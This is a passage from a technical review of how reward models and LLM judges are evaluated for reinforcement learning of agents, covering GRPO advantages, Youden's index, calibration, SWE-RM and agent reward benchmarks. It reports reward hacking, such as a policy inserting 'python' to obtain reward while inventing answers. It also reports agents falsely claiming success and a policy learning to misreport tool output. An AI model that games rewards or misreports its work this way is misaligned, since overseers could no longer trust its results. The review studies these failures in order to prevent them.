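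where S is the number of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the gold rewards and D the number that it puts in the opposite order. T_gold counts the pairs tied only in the gold rewards, and T_judge those tied only in the judge's. The value runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The measure averages τ over prompts and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

C_ranking = (1 + average τ) / 2

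Direction counts wrong signs. Let p be the share of attempts with a negative gold advantage to which the judge gives a positive one, and q the share of attempts with a positive gold advantage to which it gives a negative one. Then

C_direction = 1 / [λ/(1 − p) + (1 − λ)/(1 − q)]

The weight λ lets a developer decide which error matters more: reinforcing a poor attempt or discouraging a good one.

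Magnitude compares the sizes of the advantages:

C_magnitude = max(0, 1 − average of (A_judge − A_gold)² / variance of A_gold)

A judge can correctly identify whether each attempt is above or below the group average and still get the ranking and spread wrong, for example by scoring an attempt that is barely above average as the best in the group.

Repeatability requires the judge to score each attempt several times:

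C_repeatability = 1 − 4 × average variance of the repeated scores

The factor of 4 is there because scores between 0 and 1 can have a variance of at most 1/4.

The final score is a weighted sum of the five measures. A reward model must also reach a minimum on each measure, so that a high value on one can't offset a serious failure on another. Jiang and colleagues don't give the weights or minimums in their description of the measures.

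### A worked example

Three judges score the four attempts from the earlier example. The table shows each reward, with the resulting GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Attempt | Gold | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (+1.39) | 0.80 (+1.39) | 0.5 (+1.39) | 0.97 (0) |
| 2 | 0.6 (+0.28) | 0.45 (−0.23) | 0.3 (+0.28) | 0.97 (0) |
| 3 | 0.4 (−0.28) | 0.55 (+0.23) | 0.2 (−0.28) | 0.97 (0) |
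| 4 | 0.0 (−1.39) | 0.20 (−1.39) | 0.0 (−1.39) | 0.97 (0) |

Judge A's scores are closest to the gold rewards, with a mean absolute error of 0.175. But it swaps the middle two attempts, so training would discourage the second-best attempt and reinforce the third-best. Judge B halves every gold reward, which gives it a larger error of 0.25, but GRPO undoes the halving, so the advantages are identical to the gold ones. Judge C gives every attempt the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

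| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.485 |
| Ranking | 0.83 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Direction | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Magnitude | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |

Judge A orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. It gets half of the positive signs and half of the negative signs wrong, so its direction score is 0.5 for any λ. For Judge C, the formula for τ divides zero by zero, so the table lists τ as 0, a common convention.

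The example supports the main argument for the new measures. Mean absolute error ranks Judge A above Judge B, even though Judge B gives GRPO a perfect training signal.

### Weaknesses in the measures

Judge C gets full marks for direction, because an advantage of zero never has the wrong sign, and it would also get full marks for repeatability. If ranking, direction, magnitude and repeatability were weighted equally, it would average 0.63 despite being useless for training. The minimum values are therefore essential, although Judge C would be certain to fail only the one for magnitude.

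The measures also overlap. When the judge's scores and the gold rewards both vary within the group, the average squared difference between their advantages equals 2(1 − r), where r is the Pearson correlation between the scores and the gold rewards in that group. The magnitude score is then 2r − 1, or zero if that is negative. For Judge A, r is 0.935, which gives the 0.87 in the table. If all rewards are 0 or 1, τ also equals r, so ranking and magnitude give the same information, and the direction measure comes close to an ordinary count of wrong passes and wrong failures. This applies to Jiang and colleagues' own training, in which they converted all rewards to 0 or 1.

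Repeatability measures noise on an absolute scale, while GRPO magnifies noise when the scores in a group are close together. A judge with a noise level of 0.1 gets 0.96 for repeatability, but in the earlier calculation the same noise gave each of the middle attempts the wrong sign 12% of the time, or 28% if the judge also halved the gaps. Dividing the noise variance by the variance of the scores within each group would give a more useful figure.

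The direction measure counts every wrong sign equally. Judge A gets half the signs wrong, but the two attempts it misjudges account for only a sixth of the total size of the gold advantages. Weighting each error by the size of the gold advantage would distinguish Judge A from a judge that reverses the best and worst attempts.

Judge errors can also distort training when all attempts in a group have the same gold reward. Suppose all four attempts fail and have a gold reward of 0, but the judge gives one of them 0.1. That attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 even though it is no better than the others by the gold reward. The direction measure misses the error because there are no gold signs to compare with, and τ is undefined. Only the magnitude measure penalises it. Groups in which every attempt fails are common on difficult tasks, and Jiang and colleagues' training set included tasks that the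 starting policy had never solved in their trials.

Most importantly, Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the final score predicts downstream performance. The trained agent's average result on four agent benchmarks rose from 22.86% to 41.69%, but this gain reflects the combined effect of new training data, supervised training on successful trajectories and reinforcement learning. They didn't train comparison policies on reward models with lower scores. The five measures are therefore well motivated as diagnostics, but their predictive value is unproven. A proper test would involve training copies of one policy with GRPO on many reward models, as Malik and colleagues did with PPO, and checking whether the five measures predict the results better than accuracy does.

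### Small judges and nearly constant rewards

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some judges write a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion. Others are probes, in which a small classifier predicts the verdict from the language model's internal representation of the response and the criterion. GPT-4o supplied the labels for training the classifiers.

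The researchers tested the judges on a fixed set of answers to science questions. They measured agreement with GPT-4o by macro-F1, which balances precision and recall and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. They then used five of the judges to train the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO and four attempts per prompt. GPT-4o graded the trained policies on 100 other questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

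| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe was the most accurate judge on fixed answers but produced the worst of the five trained policies, while the 1.7B probe produced the best. The 8B judge with written verdicts took 10.7 times as much judging time as the 1.7B probe but led to a lower score.

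To find out why, Xie and colleagues examined the rewards late in training, at the point from which they took the final policies. The 8B probe gave an average reward of 1.000, with a standard deviation within groups of only 0.0005. The average was 0.911 (standard deviation 0.032) for the 1.7B probe and 0.706 (standard deviation 0.102) for the judge with written verdicts. Like Judge C, the 8B probe gave almost every attempt full marks. Its scores weren't exactly tied, however, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have magnified differences of a few ten-thousandths into advantages of ordinary size. The policy may therefore have been learning from meaningless differences rather than learning nothing.

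Xie and colleagues are right to present this only as a possible explanation, because they looked at just eight groups per judge, all from the same stage of training. By then, each policy had been trained against its judge for 800 steps, so the uniform rewards may be a result of reward hacking rather than the original cause of the poor policy. The 8B probe gave nearly perfect scores to a policy that GPT-4o gave about half marks. Rewards from the start of training would help distinguish the two explanations. More spread didn't always mean a better policy either. The judge with written verdicts had three times the spread of the 1.7B probe, but its policy was no better.

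The ranking of the judges is also uncertain, because the study reports only one training run for each. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.7B probe's policy (0.573 to 0.708) overlaps widely with the interval for written verdicts (0.523 to 0.662) and barely with the interval for the 8B probe (0.432 to 0.575). These intervals reflect the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. The probes had a further advantage over the written verdicts because they learned from the labels of GPT-4o, which also graded the final policies. This doesn't affect the comparison between the 1.7B and 8B probes.

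The study's most useful lesson for developers is to check the scores on groups of the policy's own attempts before and during training. This can be inexpensive if a stronger model can supply the gold labels. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for GPT-4o to label 3,766 criteria in 500 responses, which would make about 62 groups of eight attempts. These labels contain errors too. When a human annotator checked 600 GPT-4o labels on a related data set, agreement was 90.9% after weighting by importance. Disagreements were concentrated in softer criteria such as completeness and clarity, so the labels could be less reliable when the attempts in a group differ mainly in those qualities.

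### Failed attempts with positive advantages

All of AgentOmnia's group measures treat the gold advantage as the ideal training signal. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this advantage can reinforce failure even when the rewards are correct. Suppose a task has a pass mark of 0.5 and four attempts have gold rewards of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. All four fail, but GRPO gives the first an advantage of +1.73 because its reward is above the group average of 0.15. A judge that reproduces this advantage gets perfect scores for direction and magnitude, even though it trains the policy to repeat a failed attempt.

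Their alternative, correctness-relative policy optimisation (CoRPO), compares each attempt with the group's average or the pass mark, whichever is higher:

advantage = reward − max(pass mark, group average)

In the example, the advantages become −0.2, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, so training makes all four attempts less likely, especially the worst three. Once the group's average rises above the pass mark, the method works like GRPO without the division. Garg and colleagues tested it by training Qwen3-8B to rate candidate solutions in coding and mathematics. Policies trained with CoRPO on one subject did better on the other than policies trained with GRPO.

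Reinforcing the best of several failures can be reasonable. On a long task, learning to complete three of ten steps may help the policy learn to complete them all. Many open-ended rubrics also have no natural pass mark, and Garg and colleagues recommend their constraint only where correctness is objective and the rewards are poorly calibrated. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by using rewards of 0 or 1, which leave no differences to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails. They restart the policy partway through a successful trajectory so that some attempts can succeed.

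The best reward model also depends on the algorithm. Harsh scoring that does no harm under GRPO can do harm when the pass mark is fixed, as in CoRPO. Judge B gave the four attempts in the worked example 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.0, which worked perfectly for GRPO. Under CoRPO with a pass mark of 0.5, the same scores give advantages of 0, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.5. Training then doesn't reinforce the best attempt, and it discourages the second-best, although that attempt's gold reward of 0.6 is a pass.

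## False passes, false failures and calibration

Many judges, especially on agent tasks, give only a verdict of pass or fail, or a probability that the attempt succeeded. Such a judge can make two kinds of error. A false pass rewards an attempt that failed, and a false failure denies the reward to one that succeeded. Four measures describe these errors:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attempts that the judge passes.
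- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes.
- Precision is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded.
- Youden's index, J, is TPR − FPR. It comes from a 1950 paper on diagnostic tests. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that passes successes and failures equally often has a J of 0.

### Why accuracy misleads on hard tasks

If a share s of attempts succeed, a judge's accuracy is

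accuracy = s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − FPR)

On a hard task the success rate s is small, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how the judge grades failed attempts. If 5% of attempts succeed, a judge that fails every attempt is 95% accurate, but its J (TPR − FPR) is 0 and it gives the policy nothing to learn from. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 is only 90% accurate, but its J is 0.8.

This happened in an experiment that Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. Their method, RubricForge, starts from a generic rubric. A language model repeatedly rewrites it after seeing which labelled trajectories the judge got wrong, and the researchers keep the version that agrees best with the labels on separate trajectories. They tested it on 62 attempts at simulated customer-service tasks from the benchmark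 τ-bench. Only ten of the attempts had succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B was both the agent and the judge. The rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Judge | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every attempt | 83.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| RubricForge rubric | 77.4% | 20% | 11.5% | 0.08 |
| Generic rubric | 72.6% | 20% | 17.3% | 0.03 |
| Generic rubric with four examples | 61.3% | 30% | 32.7% | −0.03 |

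The useless judge has the highest accuracy. RubricForge made a third fewer false passes than the generic rubric (six versus nine), and both made eight false failures. But with only ten successes, J has a standard error of about 0.13, so we can't tell from these data whether any of these judges is better than chance. Estimating J on a hard task requires enough successful attempts, which may mean collecting a very large number of attempts in total.

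*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J for choosing judges that compare language models, because accuracy, precision and the F1 score all change with the share of successes. Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, ranks judges identically because it equals (1 + J)/2. A judge's overall pass rate is FPR + J × s, where s is the share of successes, so the measured gap between two models is J times the true gap. If two models succeed on 30% and 40% of tasks, a judge with a J of 0.6 will show a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

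### How J sets the direction of training

A judge with a good J can still reward more failures than successes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. It passes 90 successes and 270 failures, so its J is 0.6 but its precision is only 25%.

Group-relative training can nevertheless improve the policy. The average reward is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so a pass gives an advantage of +1.33 and a fail gives −0.75. A successful attempt usually passes and has an average advantage of +1.13. A failed attempt passes 30% of the time but still has an average advantage of −0.13. Training therefore makes success more likely, although many individual updates reinforce failed attempts or penalize successful ones.

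Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a general result. Let p be the probability that the policy fails a given prompt. The judge's pass rate is q = TPR − J × p, and the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a very large group, the difference between the average advantage of a success and that of a failure is

average advantage of successes − average advantage of failures = J/σ

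In the example, this is 0.6/0.48 = 1.25. To find the effect on the policy, Rad and colleagues write p as 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is a single adjustable parameter. The policy gradient changes z at a rate proportional to −p(1 − p) × J/σ. Each small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, the failure probability falls towards 0. If J is negative, it rises towards 1, and if J is 0, it stays where it is on average. Within the positive range, more noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, which explains the paper's title.

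The theory itself includes two exceptions. A policy that never succeeds on a prompt can't start to learn it, because it has no successes to reinforce. If training includes a divergence penalty, the policy settles between its starting point and perfect performance, and a noisier judge can then lower the final result as well as delay it.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 problems, using eight attempts per problem and no divergence penalty. They graded each attempt with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and tested the policies on 594 other problems. The untrained policy solved about 12.8% of these.

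| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted. They don't establish that noisy and clean training end at the same level, because the noisy policies were still behind when the runs stopped. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses may have grown too long and been cut off, and so received a reward of 0 even if they were on the way to a correct answer. Those extra false negatives would have made the true J lower than −0.1.

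At a J of 0.3, false passes did more damage than false failures. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for late training, in which the failure probability falls as 1/t when there are false failures and as 1/t² when there are none. But that formula predicts faster improvement with the lenient judge, which makes only false passes and did worse. The σ in the main equation explains the result better. On a prompt that the policy fails 90% of the time, σ is 0.44 for the lenient judge and 0.17 for the strict one, so the theory predicts that the strict judge teaches 2.6 times as fast. It predicts that the lenient judge teaches faster on a prompt that the policy fails only 10% of the time, but most prompts were hard for this policy. The strict judge's real advantage was probably smaller than 2.6, since the main equation assumes very large groups. In a group of eight, the strict judge would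 fail every attempt on the hard prompt 78% of the time, leaving the policy nothing to learn from, and would teach only about 1.3 times as fast as the lenient judge.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives weaker evidence on the same question. It reports the peak average unit-test reward that a policy reached under each of 25 combinations of error rates. The peak was between 0.85 and 0.91 whenever J was at least 0.2, and 0.78 when J was 0. Ten pairs of settings have the same J because their two error rates are swapped. The setting with more false failures did better in six pairs, worse in three and equally well in one. Each setting used one random seed, and the paper concludes that the results don't establish a general preference for either kind of error.

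Tolerance of noise also depends on the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of error-prone judges and programmatic checks. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when trained with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, even though J was still 0.4. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, even when the errors are random.

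### Errors that a policy can seek out

The derivation assumes that a wrong answer's chance of passing doesn't depend on which wrong answer it is. The programming experiments met this condition because a random draw decided each flip, but real judges tend to make the same mistakes on the same kinds of answer.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers, every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and no other wrong answers. At the start of training, 20% of the policy's answers are correct, and 1% are wrong but contain the phrase. The FPR is 1/80 and J is 0.89, which looks excellent. But a wrong answer with the phrase always earns the reward, while a correct answer earns it only 90% of the time, so with enough training the policy will favour the phrase. As more of the wrong answers contain it, the FPR rises towards 1 and J falls towards −0.1.

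Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on addition and subtraction problems, where they could always compute the right answer. Random errors only delayed learning, as the theory predicts. When the judge accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy learned to write code-like text with an invented result. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct judge. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the policy added it but kept doing the arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

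Another of their tests shows that the initial J can be misleading. One judge accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below. Another accepted near misses only on one side, which halved the range of wrong answers that passed. The one-sided judge therefore had a lower FPR and a higher J at the start, but training with it produced a worse policy, probably because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

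False failures were much less harmful than false passes, because a policy gains nothing by triggering them. Egashira and colleagues made a judge reject every answer in English, so it initially rejected nearly all correct answers. A Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally.

Persistent errors don't always lead to exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 problems with either the original three or so unit tests per problem or about 105. The same wrong programs passed the original tests every time. This raised the training reward by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the false passes were programs with real bugs. But in the main experiment the two policies differed by only 0.2 points on other problems, and the share of false passes didn't grow during training. The policies had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters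 and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models or models trained for longer might still learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

Gupta and Joshi report that developers get conflicting advice about whether to maximise precision or J. When errors are close to random, J is the better guide to the direction of training, because precision can be low just because the task is hard. But between two judges with a similar J, the one with fewer false passes is usually safer, since it gives the policy less to exploit. In one study on mathematics, a language-model judge had an FPR of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, giving a J of 0.50. In another, a reward model had an FPR of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2%, giving a J of 0.59. These figures would change during training, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

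### Judges that give a probability

A judge that outputs a probability becomes a pass/fail judge once a developer picks a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both TPR and FPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, and J is the height of the curve above the diagonal at a given threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes all thresholds and equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. For a judge that gives only pass or fail, AUC is (1 + J)/2.

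AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their values: of all the attempts that a judge scores at 0.7, about 70% should succeed. To measure this, an evaluator sorts the attempts into bins by score, usually ten, and computes the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |share of successes in bin m − average score in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of attempts in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a judge scores 100 attempts at 0.9, of which 60 succeed, and another 100 at 0.2, of which 20 succeed. The first bin is off by 0.3 and the second is exactly right, so the ECE is 0.15.

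Good ECE and AUC values don't ensure a useful signal for group-relative training. A judge could give 0.9 to every attempt at a task where 90% of attempts succeed, and 0.1 to every attempt at a task where 10% succeed. With equal numbers of attempts at each task, the judge's ECE would be 0 and its AUC would be 0.90. But all attempts at the same task would get the same score, so every advantage would be zero. To detect this problem, evaluators can compute AUC separately for each task and average the results.

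A judge can also rank attempts better than another judge but give less accurate scores. Quinn and colleagues tested RubricForge on WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores purchases from 0 to 1 on how well they match a request. The RubricForge rubric ranked the attempts better than the generic rubric, with a rank correlation of 0.410 against 0.370. But its scores were further from the true ones, with a mean absolute error of 0.336 against 0.288. Quinn and colleagues explain that the RubricForge rubric tended to give decisive scores such as 0.2 or 1.0, while the true scores varied more smoothly.

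The difference in absolute error is statistically significant, but the test had only 56 attempts, so the 0.04 difference between rank correlations could easily be due to chance. If the difference in rank correlation is real, the better ranking matters more for GRPO than the larger absolute error.

### SWE-RM

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of AUC and calibration for agents. It develops reward models for agents that fix problems in real software projects. Unit tests are the usual reward for this work, but they can be unreliable and don't distinguish between two failed attempts. The reward model instead reads the whole trajectory and the proposed code change, then judges whether the agent solved the problem, answering YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES relative to NO.

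The study began with two early versions of a reward model, A and B, that were almost equally good at best-of-N selection, raising the share of problems solved by 4.7% and 4.5%. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while the one trained with B became unstable and collapsed. A's AUC was 0.095 higher and its calibration error was about a third of B's, differences that did not show up in the best-of-N results.

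The comparison can't separate the effects of AUC and calibration, because A was better on both. The training data also differed. Both versions were trained on 20,000 trajectories, but A's came from several agents and problem collections, with two successes for every failure. B's came from one agent, Claude Sonnet 4, and one collection, with four failures for every success. B may have failed because its training data was less similar to the policy's trajectories.

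Shum and colleagues also argue that if the score directly multiplies the policy gradient, every failure that outscores a success pushes the policy more strongly towards the failure. 1 − AUC is the share of success-failure pairs in which this happens. They then argue that perfectly calibrated scores give the same average update as true labels, but this isn't true in general. A judge that gives every attempt the overall success rate as its score is perfectly calibrated, yet its average update is zero. Their argument also uses raw scores, whereas their training method compares attempts within a group as GRPO does, so halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the advantages unchanged.

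Their data experiments show that best-of-N can miss large changes in calibration. Changing the training mix from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures lowered best-of-32 on one agent's attempts only from 62.0% to 60.2%. AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.778, but calibration error rose from 0.080 to 0.349. Best-of-N improved with more training data up to about 25,000 trajectories and changed little after that, while separation and calibration kept improving up to 100,000.

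The final model, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved 51.6% with a single attempt and 62.0% when SWE-RM chose from 32 attempts. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, the share rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. An older reward model, the SWE-Gym verifier, had nearly the same AUC as SWE-RM on the Flash attempts (0.776 against 0.783) but reached only 51.2% in best-of-32. AUC therefore can't replace a best-of-N test for a reward model meant to select among attempts.

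For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and sampled 16 attempts per problem. Their best reward combined the unit tests with SWE-RM's score:

- 1 + score if the tests passed
- −0.5 + score if the agent didn't finish
- the score alone otherwise

Calibration matters here because the score must be on a sensible scale relative to the test result it is added to. A failure (0) with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9, and a success (1) with a score of 0.1 gets 1.1, so bad scores can nearly erase the difference between failure and success.

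The policy trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for unit tests alone. SWE-RM's score alone gave faster progress at first but a weaker final result than the combination. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks. It includes a policy trained with a poorly calibrated reward model that had similar best-of-N performance.

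| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Unit tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 problems and could be partly chance, but the combined reward also leads on all four other benchmarks. The poor results in the last row are too large to dismiss, and they are good evidence that best-of-N alone is an unsafe way to choose a reward model for training. They are weaker evidence about calibration, because that reward model also had a lower AUC and learned from only 5,000 trajectories, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM. A cleaner experiment would adjust a poorly calibrated model's scores to match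 observed success rates without changing their order. AUC would then stay the same, so any improvement in training would be due to calibration.

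## Testing reward models on agents' tasks

Evaluators can measure a judge's false passes and false failures only on trajectories with trustworthy labels, and labelling agents' work is slow. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) spent about 800 hours labelling 1,019 attempts at tasks on computers and phones. Other benchmarks save some of this time by labelling single steps or by recording which of two trajectories is better. Benchmarks also differ in what the judge sees and what counts as success, so a judge that does well on one can do poorly on another.

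### What the judge sees and what counts as success

A trajectory can contain screenshots, the text of web pages, the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the output of its tools. Evaluators rarely give a judge all of it. Sun and colleagues' standard set-up includes the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, give judges of web agents the reasoning, the actions and the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements). *CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, covers desktop software. With one of its prompts, the judge must infer the agent's actions by comparing consecutive screenshots. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, use only text: the list of available tools, the conversation, and every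 tool call with its output.

Definitions of success also differ. Suppose an agent buys the product the user asked for and a second one that nobody wanted. Lù and colleagues label success and side effects separately, so an expert could mark this attempt as a success with a side effect. *CUARewardBench* would count it as a failure because someone would have to undo the extra purchase. Sun and colleagues fail an attempt if the agent gives a correct answer that it neither found nor checked in the environment. A judge needs to know the annotators' rules, or it may get a low score only because it defines success differently. Sun and colleagues put their rules in the judging prompt.

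### An answer that contradicts the tool output

A simple case shows why the final message isn't enough. A user wants the cheapest train that arrives before noon. The agent calls a timetable tool, which returns one train that arrives at 11:35 and costs €62 and another that arrives at 12:20 and costs €45. In one attempt, the agent recommends the €62 train. In another, it recommends the €45 train and says that it arrives at 11:20.

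A judge that reads only the final messages sees two clear, polite answers in which both trains arrive before noon. The second train is cheaper, so the judge prefers the second answer, which is false. If these two attempts formed a group, GRPO would give the false answer an advantage of +1 and the true one −1, and the policy would learn to misreport timetables. A judge that also sees the tool output can compare 11:20 with 12:20 and reject the second answer. The planning rubric in Wang and colleagues' benchmark gives the lowest mark, 1 out of 5, to any trajectory that attributes a fact to a tool whose output contradicts it.

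Access to the evidence helps only if the judge uses it, though, and in several of the benchmarks, judges often relied on the agent's own account of what it did instead.

### Experts, judges and rules on the web

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks come from five existing benchmarks and range from online shopping to office work in business software. Six experts labelled the trajectories for success, side effects and repetitive loops. A second annotator also labelled one agent's attempts at one benchmark and agreed with the original success labels 89.3% of the time.

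Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges. The most precise, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, reached 69.8% precision, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed had failed. The five benchmarks' own programmatic checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the successful attempts. In one task, for example, the agent must find the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The check accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that gives the same answer in a full sentence.

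Lù and colleagues conclude that the judges' precision is too low for them to be useful in training. But precision depends on how hard the tasks are. The paper's figures for WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, are enough to calculate both error rates.

| WebArena, 310 attempts | GPT-4o judge | Programmatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Successes passed | 106 of 119 (89%) | 64 of 119 (54%) |
| Failures passed | 45 of 191 (24%) | 17 of 191 (9%) |
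| Precision | 70% | 79% |
| J | 0.66 | 0.45 |

The judge is clearly better than the checks by Youden's index, despite its lower precision. That would make it the better reward for group-relative training if the errors were random, but they are not. In one case, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt. A policy could learn to make such claims, whereas the checks tend to reject full sentences, which would at worst teach it to answer tersely.

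Both methods also misrank agents. According to the experts, GPT-4o completed 42.3% of the WebArena tasks and Qwen2.5-VL completed 33.3%. The checks put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, with 29.5% against GPT-4o's 25.6%, and so did the judge, with 52.6% against 50.0%.

Other errors came from missed details. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found it and put it in the cart but never paid, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another task, the agent opened the second product in the first row instead of the one in the second row. It said the product was in the right place, and the judge accepted this.

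The judges were much worse at detecting side effects. Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with four combinations of inputs, and only about 7% of the trajectories it flagged for side effects had any. A developer who penalised every flagged attempt would mostly be penalising attempts without side effects. Giving the judge information about the page improved its precision on success only slightly, from 60.7% with neither a screenshot nor an accessibility tree to 64.5% with the final screenshot and 62.1% with both.

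### Judging work on computers and phones

OSReward is newer and broader. Its agents, built on models from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families, worked on live websites, Android, Windows and Ubuntu for up to 100 steps. Three people independently labelled each trajectory, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. In the final set, 43% of trajectories succeeded. The success rate was 30% in a harder subset of 284 trajectories, most of which the annotators had disagreed on.

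Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges and then trained two of their own, called OS-Shepherd. The table gives percentage results for six of these models, along with J, which is calculated from those results.

| Judge | Successes passed, full set | Failures caught, full set | Successes passed, hard set | Failures caught, hard set | J, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 0.40 |
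| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 45.5 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 44.4 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 17.2 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 | 0.00 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6 | 86.0 | 66.3 | 57.6 | 0.24 |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest accuracy on the full set, 89.7%. On the hard set its accuracy is 69.7%, the same as that of a judge that marks every attempt as a failure, but Opus has a J of 0.40 and such a judge has a J of 0. The 2025 findings are already dated. GPT-4o, the most precise judge on AgentRewardBench, has a precision of about 70% on both that benchmark and OSReward, while Opus reaches about 86% on OSReward.

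Most judges are too lenient. Accepting an unfinished task as complete is the most common error for every judge tested and accounts for two-thirds of all errors. False passes outnumber false failures by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Judges catch planning failures, which show up in the agent's text, more reliably than failures visible only on the screen. They perform best on phone tasks and worst on Windows tasks.

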